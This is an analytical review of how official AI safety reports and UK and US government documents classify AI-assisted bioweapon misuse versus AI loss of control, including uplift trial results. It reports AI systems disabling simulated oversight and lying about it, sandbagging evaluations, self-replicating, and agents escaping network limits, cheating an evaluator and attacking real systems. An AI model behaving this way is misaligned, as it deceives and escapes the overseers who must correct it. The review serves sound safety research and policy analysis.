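# How the International AI Safety Report and government bodies separate biological misuse from loss of control

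## How the International AI Safety Report classifies biological risk

Official assessments of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually put two of the gravest possible harms in separate chapters: biological weapons that a person makes with an AI system's help, and loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The assessments separate these harms by whether the cause is a person's intention or the system's own behaviour. An AI-initiated biological attack, which an AI system plans and pursues without any person having asked for it, is hard to classify because it uses biological means but results from a loss of control. Whether any official body has a threat model for such an attack (a step-by-step account of who or what causes a harm, by what means, and what would stop it) depends first on how the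 documents define the two categories.

The main international assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Governments requested it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim version was published in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The first edition had 96 contributing experts, including a panel with nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (Bengio, 2025). The second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 100 contributing experts, and its panel had nominees from 29 countries and the same three organisations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United States had a nominee in 2025 but has none on the 2026 list.

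The International AI Safety Report is official only in a limited sense. Governments commissioned it and chose the panel, and the UK government's AI institute supplies part of the secretariat. But the independent writers have full discretion over the content, and both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it. Neither edition recommends specific policies. Scientists therefore decide how the report classifies a risk, and governments may classify it differently.

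### Three categories of risk

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. The most familiar examples are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report also includes broadly capable models that work on biological data, such as those that predict protein structures. The biology chapter covers both kinds.

Both full editions sort the risks into three groups. Malicious use, or misuse, is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Malfunctions are harms that result from a system failing, even if no user intends harm. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy.

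| Category | Bengio, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; **biological and chemical attacks** | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; **biological and chemical risks** |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; **loss of control** | Reliability; **loss of control** |
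| Systemic risks | Labour market; global research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The interim report of May 2024 already made this division. It listed biology among the malicious uses, under the heading "dual-use science", and loss of control among the malfunctions.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed the previous edition's scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. It also changed "attacks" to "risks" in the biology chapter's title, which no longer implies an attacker, but kept the chapter under malicious use.

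### The threat model in the biology chapter

The chapter's causal chain starts with a person. Bengio's 2025 edition distinguishes novices, who typically have a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant discipline, from experts, who typically have a doctorate or more. AI might help novices make or obtain existing weapons. It might help experts design more dangerous or more targeted weapons, or make existing ones with less effort. Some evaluators count any member of the public as a novice, others reserve "expert" for people with decades of experience, and some define neither term, which makes it hard to tell how many people a given result applies to.

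The chapter then follows the stages of developing an ordinary biological or chemical product, because a weapon would go through much the same ones: planning, acquisition, design, building and testing, mass production and formulation, and release. Language models help most visibly with planning, where they gather scattered public information faster than a person with a search engine can. They can also advise on laboratory work, while specialised biological tools help with design. Bengio and colleagues add that newer systems can troubleshoot over video and audio, and can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory.

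The barriers to making a biological weapon are mostly physical. A novice with a good plan still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skills. The International AI Safety Report notes that mass production, stabilisation and dispersal are hard enough to have caused failures in state weapons programmes. The 2025 edition stated without qualification that substantial expertise and resources remained necessary. The 2026 edition is more guarded. It attributes the view that these barriers still hold novices back to "some experts", and says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers continue to constrain anyone.

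The International AI Safety Report's biology chapter includes several countermeasures aimed at people who might misuse AI. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what models answer, and restrict some powerful biological tools to selected researchers. These measures all act on a request, so they assume that someone makes one. The chapter also covers measures that would help against an attack whether a person or an AI system was behind it, though it does not spell this out. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health authorities can extend disease surveillance, improve vaccines and reduce the spread of pathogens indoors.

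Reported cases of concern have also involved people. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biology research, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). A developer that watches for suspicious users will find cases involving users, so these cases provide little evidence about other routes to harm.

### Uplift, and why it is hard to measure

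The practical effect of this help is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with a baseline such as internet search. In an uplift study, one group does a task with the AI, another does the same task with only the baseline, and researchers compare the results.

Researchers cannot test the risk directly by having volunteers try to build a weapon. Even coming close to such an experiment might break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could give an attacker useful information. Researchers instead use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", which are similar but harmless procedures such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Governments have further evidence, especially on the use of AI by states, but much of it is classified. Most evaluations also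 test one tool at a time, although a real project might use several. Bengio and colleagues do not know whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

Laboratory studies can also take months to plan and run, and developers may have replaced the models by then. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where staff with no laboratory experience tried a harmless bacterial procedure, halfway between a classroom exercise and real research.

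### What the tests have found

The first results gave little cause for alarm. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, correctly answered 60–75% of a set of questions relevant to biological weapons. But researchers found that attack plans made with a range of AI models were not significantly better than plans made with only the internet.

The main new evidence in Bengio's 2025 edition of the report comes from OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Evaluators rated o1's plans better than plans by PhD experts 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to those of PhD experts 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. OpenAI raised its own assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". However, the evaluators only compared documents, and OpenAI did not test how useful o1 was to novices. The model's instructions also left out safety information, which could cause a serious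 accident. As of that edition, nobody had published a test of how well novices work in a laboratory under an LLM's guidance.

The headline figure in the 2026 edition came from a later OpenAI model, o3, which outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The test uses written questions with several possible answers to measure practical knowledge that experts find difficult, but no one has to carry out the advice.

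In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that its model had the dangerous capability, and Anthropic wrote that it could not rule the capability out. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used models that soon went out of date.

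The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, had helped fund a further trial of how much AI helps novices in practice, but the results were not yet public. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published later the same month, very probably reports this trial, since it lists the Forum as a funder.

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 people could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The staff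 who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a post hoc statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success modestly less likely or more than twice as likely. The AI group also got further, with a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

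This result does not rule out that AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two groups, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never joined the separate tasks into one project. Leaving out acquisition and setup may hide help that AI could give, while the simplified tasks make success look easier than it would be.

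In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems to solve at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of problems, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs beat experts working without AI. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the relevant information.

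The two studies may differ partly because AI supplies knowledge while laboratory work demands hands-on skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, draws roughly this contrast between digital analysis and physical work. But some participants in the laboratory trial went wrong before the hands-on work began. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had also requested and used wrong materials,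 and only 29 had chosen an approach that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on step from 21% to as much as 41%.

Much of the failure, then, may have come from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so they expect a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that lab inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

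The newest trial points the other way. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection tested a pre-release version of its Beam model against Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known dangerous virus with the help of one or the other. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Beam helped less than Kimi K3 and concludes that neither gives novices material uplift. The company warns that the sample was small and included one extreme score. Because the trial mainly compared two AI models, it is better evidence of what Beam's release would add to the models already available than of what either model adds to an internet search.

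At the end of 2026, there is good evidence that models provide large uplift on computer-based tasks. For laboratory work, the largest trial found no significant benefit, but it tested models now more than a year old, and newer models no longer seem to have some of their weaknesses. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than further argument about the old one. Reflection reports that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

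### Agents and automated laboratories

None of these studies tests what an AI system might do without being asked. Uplift is the difference AI makes to what a person achieves, and when researchers also scored models working alone, they set the tasks. The biology chapters discuss autonomy at some length, but mainly as another way for AI to help people.

Bengio's 2025 edition defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. The definition appears in the biology chapter mainly to avoid confusion with biological "agents" such as viruses and toxins. The chapter then describes "self-driving labs", in which AI and robots design, build, test and improve something without human intervention. One such lab completed 20 rounds of improvement in two months, work that would take people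 six to twelve months. Bengio warns that robots might capture intricate manual skills and so open advanced biology to people with less technical ability. He adds that full automation remains difficult, partly because the machines break down.

The 2026 edition describes more capable agents that can review literature, form hypotheses, design experiments, and operate specialised biological software and laboratory equipment. Bengio and colleagues again explain how this helps the user. Agents speed up the work, and a plain-language interface lets people use sophisticated tools they could not run before. The open questions at the end of the chapter include whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables novices, but not whether an agent might pursue a harmful biological goal that nobody gave it.

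The 2025 biology chapter mentions loss of control only in a passage on nuclear weapons. Bengio writes that some experts worry giving AI systems the authority to decide on a launch could lead to critical errors or a loss of control. The 2026 biology chapter does not mention loss of control.

Writers outside the report mostly treat agents the same way. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-step biological tasks that involve using software, and finds that the leading models match or exceed human experts. It warns that such agents could lower the expertise needed for misuse. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some design work on their own, and concludes that a wider range of actors could misuse them and that experts could test many more designs.

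Yet the person's contribution to the computer-based part of the work may already be shrinking. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. They take this as a sign that people do not yet know how to get the best out of the models. It also means that the skill on those written and computer-based problems often came from the model rather than the person. In the chapter's threat model, a person still supplies the intention, the materials and the laboratory work. An AI-initiated attack would need a source for each of these, beginning with some tendency in the system to attempt it. Bengio and colleagues discuss such harmful tendencies in the chapter on loss of control.

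## How the report treats loss of control, and where biology enters

In the biology chapters of the International AI Safety Report, a person intends the attack. The report covers AI systems that act against people's intentions mainly in its chapters on loss of control. The 2025 edition defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Its definition of loss of control requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition replaces this phrase with the stricter condition that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

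The 2026 chapter separates loss-of-control scenarios from present-day cases of AI behaving in ways nobody wanted, which the report covers in its chapter on reliability. If a system misbehaves and its operators switch it off, they have not lost control of it in the report's sense.

People can also lose control without any resistance from the AI, by handing over important decisions and no longer overseeing them. This passive loss of control can happen because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or because people have come to trust the system. Competition encourages it, since a company or government that delegates less may fall behind. In active loss of control, the AI behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. Both editions concentrate on the active kind, which would include an AI-initiated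 biological attack because the system would be working against the people overseeing it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio reports that some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. By 2026, sceptics argued that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio thought the evidence had changed. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published at the launch of the 2026 edition, he described several concerns as "only theoretical until this year".

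### From two conditions to three

According to Bengio's 2025 chapter, the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems become capable of undermining control and whether any of them would use their capabilities that way. Capability is not enough without some reason to expect the harmful use.

An AI system might undermine control because somebody designed or instructed it to. The more common worry is misalignment, an AI's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Training can produce this tendency in at least two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misspecification. In one study, people working under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, often with invented quotations. A system may also learn the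 wrong goal from correct rewards, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an AI to pick up a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location.

There is also a mathematical argument that a capable system with almost any wrong goal would have an incentive to escape oversight, because most goals are harder to achieve under an overseer who might interfere. Bengio points out that nobody can directly observe an AI model's "goals", and that some of the key mathematical models falsely assume every way of generalising from training is equally likely. Even if the argument holds, it predicts only resistance to oversight and gives no reason to expect a biological attack over any other kind of harm.

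The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls the two conditions for loss of control "sufficient capabilities" and "harmful propensity", and adds a third, an "enabling deployment environment". This means that people must put the system somewhere it has, or can gain, the opportunity to cause harm. The 2025 edition treated the deployment environment mainly as a factor that raises or lowers the capabilities a system would need.

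The 2026 chapter describes the environment by its criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI system interacts with, such as an energy grid, a financial system or a cloud computing platform. Access means the channels through which the system can affect the world, including the internet and external software. Permissions are the actions it is allowed to take, such as running code, making payments or opening accounts. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The environment is the third condition and the one governments can most easily regulate. Bengio and colleagues list possible rules on access and permissions among the decisions policymakers face now.

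### The two capability tables

Both editions include a table of capabilities that, in some combination, might let an AI system undermine control, but neither edition specifies which combination would be enough.

| Capability | Bengio, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously as an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Yes | Yes |
| Inferring what people believe and want | Yes | Yes |
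| Situational awareness | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Yes | Yes |
| Evading oversight | Yes, as "scheming" | Yes, as "oversight evasion" |
| AI development | Yes | No |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | No |
| General research and development | Yes | No |

Neither table names biology. The closest entry is general research and development in the 2025 table, which Bengio describes as conducting research and developing technologies "across a range of domains". Those domains would include biology, although the chapter does not single it out.

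The omissions from the 2026 table are only weak evidence of a step away from biology. Bengio and colleagues label the table a "non-exhaustive selection", and the text of the chapter discusses two of the missing entries, offensive capabilities and the automation of AI research. General scientific research is missing from the text too, so a reader of the chapter would learn that an AI system might deceive, persuade and copy itself, but not that its scientific ability might affect what it could do once out of control.

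### How far AI systems have come

Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition that existing systems could not undermine human control, and that experts agreed. A year later Bengio and colleagues had more evidence of relevant behaviour, nearly all of it from staged tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or was easy to detect. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several capabilities over a long period, and Bengio and colleagues judged long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible".

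That judgement dates from February 2026 and has quickly become outdated. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had already reported rapid progress on a common measure of autonomy. Researchers time how long a set of software and reasoning tasks takes a person, then find the length of task that the best AI systems complete half the time. This length rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within about a year. According to the 2026 edition, it had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it would double twice more after the October 2025 update and pass eight hours, a full working day, by December 2026. Success half the time is far from reliable operation, but this projection does not assume that progress has sped up.

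An incident between May and July 2026 is more direct evidence. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In February, the International AI Safety Report's cyberattack chapter had found no reports of AI systems carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish.

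Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he names three conditions for loss of control: the system has a goal that conflicts with people's intentions, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He says all three came together in "a real system, not a laboratory". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he also chaired, lists the same three conditions, so the press release does not independently confirm them. The panel also defines loss of control more loosely than that edition does, as people being unable to dependably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The incident would not count under the edition's stricter definition, since people stopped it.

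Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI misdiagnoses a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model, and so draws attention away from the company's liability. The panel partly agrees, since it calls neglected cybersecurity practices the "immediate lesson". Both accounts can be right if loss of control requires a permissive environment as well as a misaligned system.

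The incident shows agents pursuing harmful steps that nobody had specified, which makes the starting point of an AI-initiated biological attack less hypothetical. But people had assigned those agents to cybersecurity work, and the harm was to computer systems. The incident provides no evidence about whether an AI system could obtain materials or get laboratory work done.

### Where the chapters refer to each other

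The loss-of-control chapters are general enough to cover a biological attack, but no cross-reference directs readers to the details. The 2025 biology chapter mentions loss of control only in connection with nuclear launch decisions, and the 2026 one does not mention it. The 2025 loss-of-control chapter refers once to the section on malicious use as a whole, when noting that AI could have catastrophic consequences "without loss of control". Biological attacks therefore appear as an alternative to loss of control rather than a possible result of it.

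The October 2025 update was much shorter but covered both subjects. Bengio and colleagues wrote under "Biological risk" that AI systems could now handle some research workflows independently, and that laboratories running automated experiments were becoming more useful. Under "Monitoring and controllability" they wrote that some models could detect tests and change their behaviour. Neither passage refers to the other.

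In the 2026 edition, the loss-of-control chapter refers to the malicious-use chapter on cyberattacks but has no equivalent reference for biology. The cyberattack reference appears in a discussion of how an AI system might deter or prevent people's attempts to regain control. However, the cyberattack chapter is about human attackers rather than loss of control. In its discussion of automation, Bengio and colleagues warn that removing people from the work would let attackers operate at a greater scale.

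Both editions acknowledge that this area is underdeveloped. Bengio writes that researchers have laid out the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". He adds that the consequences need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Bengio and colleagues list, among the main evidence gaps, a lack of detailed threat modelling of how the relevant capabilities and propensities might develop. The chapters do not work through any route from a misaligned system to mass harm in detail, whether biological or not.

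### One attack, classified three ways

If an AI system plays a large part in a biological attack, whether the attack counts as misuse or loss of control depends on what people asked the system to do.

An attack is malicious use if a person asked the AI for help with it, however much of the work the AI did. The biology chapter covers this case stage by stage, and the safeguards built into AI models respond to the person's request.

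The case is harder to classify if a person told the system to escape human control and it then caused the attack on its own. A figure in Bengio's 2025 edition sorts loss-of-control scenarios by whether the AI actively undermines control and, if so, whether someone designed or instructed it to. By this test, the case is active and intended loss of control. Bengio thinks that one motivated person could in principle cause this, given a sufficiently capable system and no adequate safeguards. That person might want to cause harm, protect the system from interference, or let a superior AI take humanity's place.

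If a user intentionally causes loss of control in order to do harm, the case falls across two of the report's categories. It is malicious use, but the report classes loss of control as a malfunction, and this system did what its user told it to do. The system may not count as misaligned, because the 2025 chapter at one point describes misalignment as a conflict with the intentions of "both its developers and its users". Bengio writes that there has been little work on safeguards against intentional loss of control.

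In the last version, a misaligned system pursued the attack without anyone asking it to. This falls under active, unintended loss of control in the figure, the kind that researchers have studied most, but the report does not trace the steps such an attack would take. The loss-of-control chapters explain how a harmful tendency might arise and how a system might resist correction, while the biology chapters explain what stands between a plan and a working weapon. None of these chapters considers how well a misaligned system could overcome those barriers, or which safeguards would still work if no one had made a request.

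Under the strict 2026 definition used by Bengio and colleagues, an attack that did its damage while operators could still switch the system off would not count as loss of control. It would be classed as a reliability failure, alongside invented legal citations and faulty code. The UN panel's looser definition would handle this case better, since operators who failed to stop the system in time could not reliably constrain it.

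### The case for separate chapters

There are good reasons to keep the two subjects apart. Uplift studies measure what people achieve with an AI system's help, while research on loss of control examines how the system itself behaves, often in staged situations, and how training produces that behaviour. Specialists in one field may lack the expertise to judge the other. A detailed public account of how an AI system could carry out a biological attack might also help a human attacker. Bengio and colleagues call such material an "information hazard" when they explain why biological risk is hard to study.

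The safeguards differ too. Those in the biology chapters are refusals, filters, restricted tools and DNA screening. For loss of control, the 2026 edition describes research on training models to prevent misalignment, examining their internal workings, using some AI systems to oversee others, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Most of these measures do not depend on a misaligned system's goal, so if they work, they should stop a biological plan as well as a financial one. A separate biological scenario would therefore add little to the report.

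These measures may not work. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem and describe the field of AI control, which tries to manage systems that may be misaligned, as "nascent". If the measures fail, the remaining protection is whatever limits the harm a system can do, and that depends on the type of harm. For biology, someone has to work out which laboratories, suppliers and design tools an AI system should not be able to use unsupervised. With separate chapters, this task falls to no one, because biology specialists can reasonably leave misaligned systems to the loss-of-control chapter, and that chapter's writers can reasonably leave pathogens to the biologists.

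The report could fix this without merging the chapters, because the 2026 edition's third condition already provides a place to discuss what access or permissions an agent should have in a biological laboratory. The condition's examples of critical environments are energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing. The reliability chapter names scientific research as a setting where an agent's failures could matter more than usual, and the biology chapter describes agents that can operate laboratory equipment, but the loss-of-control chapter does not discuss agents' access to biological laboratories.

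## What UK and US government documents say, 2023 to 2026

The UK government separated misuse from loss of control in October 2023, in papers for the Bletchley Park summit, before the International AI Safety Report was published. That same month, President Joe Biden signed an order that made a similar distinction in US policy. The UK still tests AI systems for both risks, but the US has revoked Biden's order, and its newer policies concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons.

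### The UK's summit papers

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, sorts risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It lists biological weapons under misuse, among the things that AI "may help bad actors" to design. The government said the paper was not official policy. Bengio was one of the paper's eight expert reviewers, which may partly explain why the International AI Safety Report later used such similar categories.

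Like Bengio's later 2025 edition, the paper says active loss of control depends on a system's capabilities and its disposition to use them. It reports early signs of three relevant capabilities in AI systems: manipulating people, attacking computer systems, and copying themselves and adapting without help.

That list does not include biology. The section comes closest when it says that future agents might outdo human experts in "weapons design", among other fields relevant to loss of control, but it does not specify the type of weapon. The government reasoned that AI was "confined almost exclusively to the digital realm", so the most immediate dangers were manipulation and software attacks. Yet its misuse section describes language models sending instructions directly to laboratory robots, and a system that can manipulate people may be able to get them to do the laboratory work instead. The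 government did link misuse to loss of control for cyberattacks. The loss-of-control section refers back to the earlier discussion of cyber misuse and adds that future agents may carry out attacks on their own.

The organisers' *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) narrowed the focus to two categories, misuse and loss of control. Misuse covers cases where "a bad actor is aided by new AI capabilities", such as biological attacks. Loss of control covers advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions, and it also had its own roundtable, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023).

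One summit document, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), brings the two subjects together. In it, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and said they were especially concerned about "such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Read literally, "such risks" covers both kinds of risk in both domains, including an unintended loss of control in biotechnology.

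The signatories may equally have meant misuse in biotechnology and control failures in cybersecurity, and the declaration does not describe how a misaligned system could lead to a biological attack. Still, the sentence is the clearest in these UK and summit documents to mention unintended AI behaviour and biology together.

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, this time without China, separated the two risks again. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives two criteria for severe risk in consecutive paragraphs and does not connect them. The first is whether a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. The second is whether it has a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example through deception or by copying itself without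 permission.

The wording matters because the ministers wanted to turn these criteria into thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. An AI system that pursued a biological attack by itself would not be assisting a non-state actor, so it would meet the weapons criterion only if it could also help one. It would meet the oversight criterion if it evaded its overseers, whatever it then did. Only the oversight criterion mentions propensity, so a developer could test a model's biological capabilities thoroughly without testing what the model tends to do with them. The UK government's press release on the agreement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, mentions the weapons risk first.

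### How the AI Security Institute divides its work

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the change reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated". The institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name, and in March 2025 it published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

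The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The third chapter covers chemistry and biology, and the institute later describes it as being about risks from "human misuse". The fifth covers loss of control, or risks from "models themselves behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways". The report thus applies the same division as the International AI Safety Report to a government's own test results.

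The biology tests measure knowledge, planning and practical advice. Models first outscored biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended questions in 2024, and by 2025 the best scored almost 90% higher than experts on troubleshooting questions. In another study, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure if they used AI rather than only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also writes that novices with an LLM can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. It gives no figures, so nobody can properly compare this claim with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit.

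Some of these tests involve agents, and in each case the testers supplied the goal. With only high-level instructions, models could find and retrieve genetic sequences from online databases, but they struggled to complete the whole design task. The institute presents this as a way to speed up research and open it to people with less expertise.

For loss of control, the UK AI Security Institute tested two capabilities. One was self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 simplified tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up a lasting copy. The institute cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model would spontaneously try to copy itself.

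The other capability was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do it when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no explicit reasoning about sandbagging, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

The loss-of-control chapter does not mention biology, but the two subjects are connected by sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The UK AI Security Institute points out that sandbagging could hide dangerous capabilities and lead a developer to release a model without proper safeguards. Those capabilities could include biological skill. The results of the biology tests therefore depend on the assumption that models are not sandbagging, which only the loss-of-control tests examine.

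The institute's chapter on safeguards deals with misuse. The institute's staff pose as attackers and try to get a model to give forbidden answers. They found a general way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but biological misuse had become one of the best-defended areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one leading system, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later.

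The UK AI Security Institute had listed no second edition of the report by late November 2026, but its posts from that year show the division continuing. In October it published two pieces of chemistry and biology work. In one, it studied whether removing data from training makes open biological models safer. In the other, it tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, any safeguard that relies on restricting access to the originals would be weaker, whether a person or an AI system is seeking the tool.

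The institute's work on unsanctioned behaviour became much more concrete in 2026. During one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October the institute examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through the software supply chain, the shared components that other programs depend on. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This evidence comes from cybersecurity, as does the OpenAI incident that the UN panel described.

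### The Biden administration's definition and tests

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) put both risks into a single definition. A "dual-use foundation model" was a large, broadly trained AI model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
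- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The word "or" joins the examples, so one was enough. CNAS (2023), a US think tank, read them as three national security risks.

Companies developing such models had to report their test results to the government. Until official testing guidance appeared, the reports had to include the results of any tests of how far a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors", and of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The order listed these as separate items and did not address how one might affect the other.

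The rest of the order's part on safety and security gave biology far more attention than evasion of control, which had no subsection of its own. A subsection on CBRN threats addressed "the risk of AI being misused", with a particular focus on biological weapons. It commissioned a study from the National Academies and an assessment from the Department of Homeland Security. It also began a scheme to screen purchases of synthetic DNA, which federally funded researchers would have to use. The order's reporting rules set a computing power threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

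The order's definition of AI, taken from an existing law, referred to systems working towards "human-defined objectives". That describes misuse better than it describes a system with a goal nobody gave it. The order clearly took account of deceptive systems, but most of its practical measures were for dangerous users.

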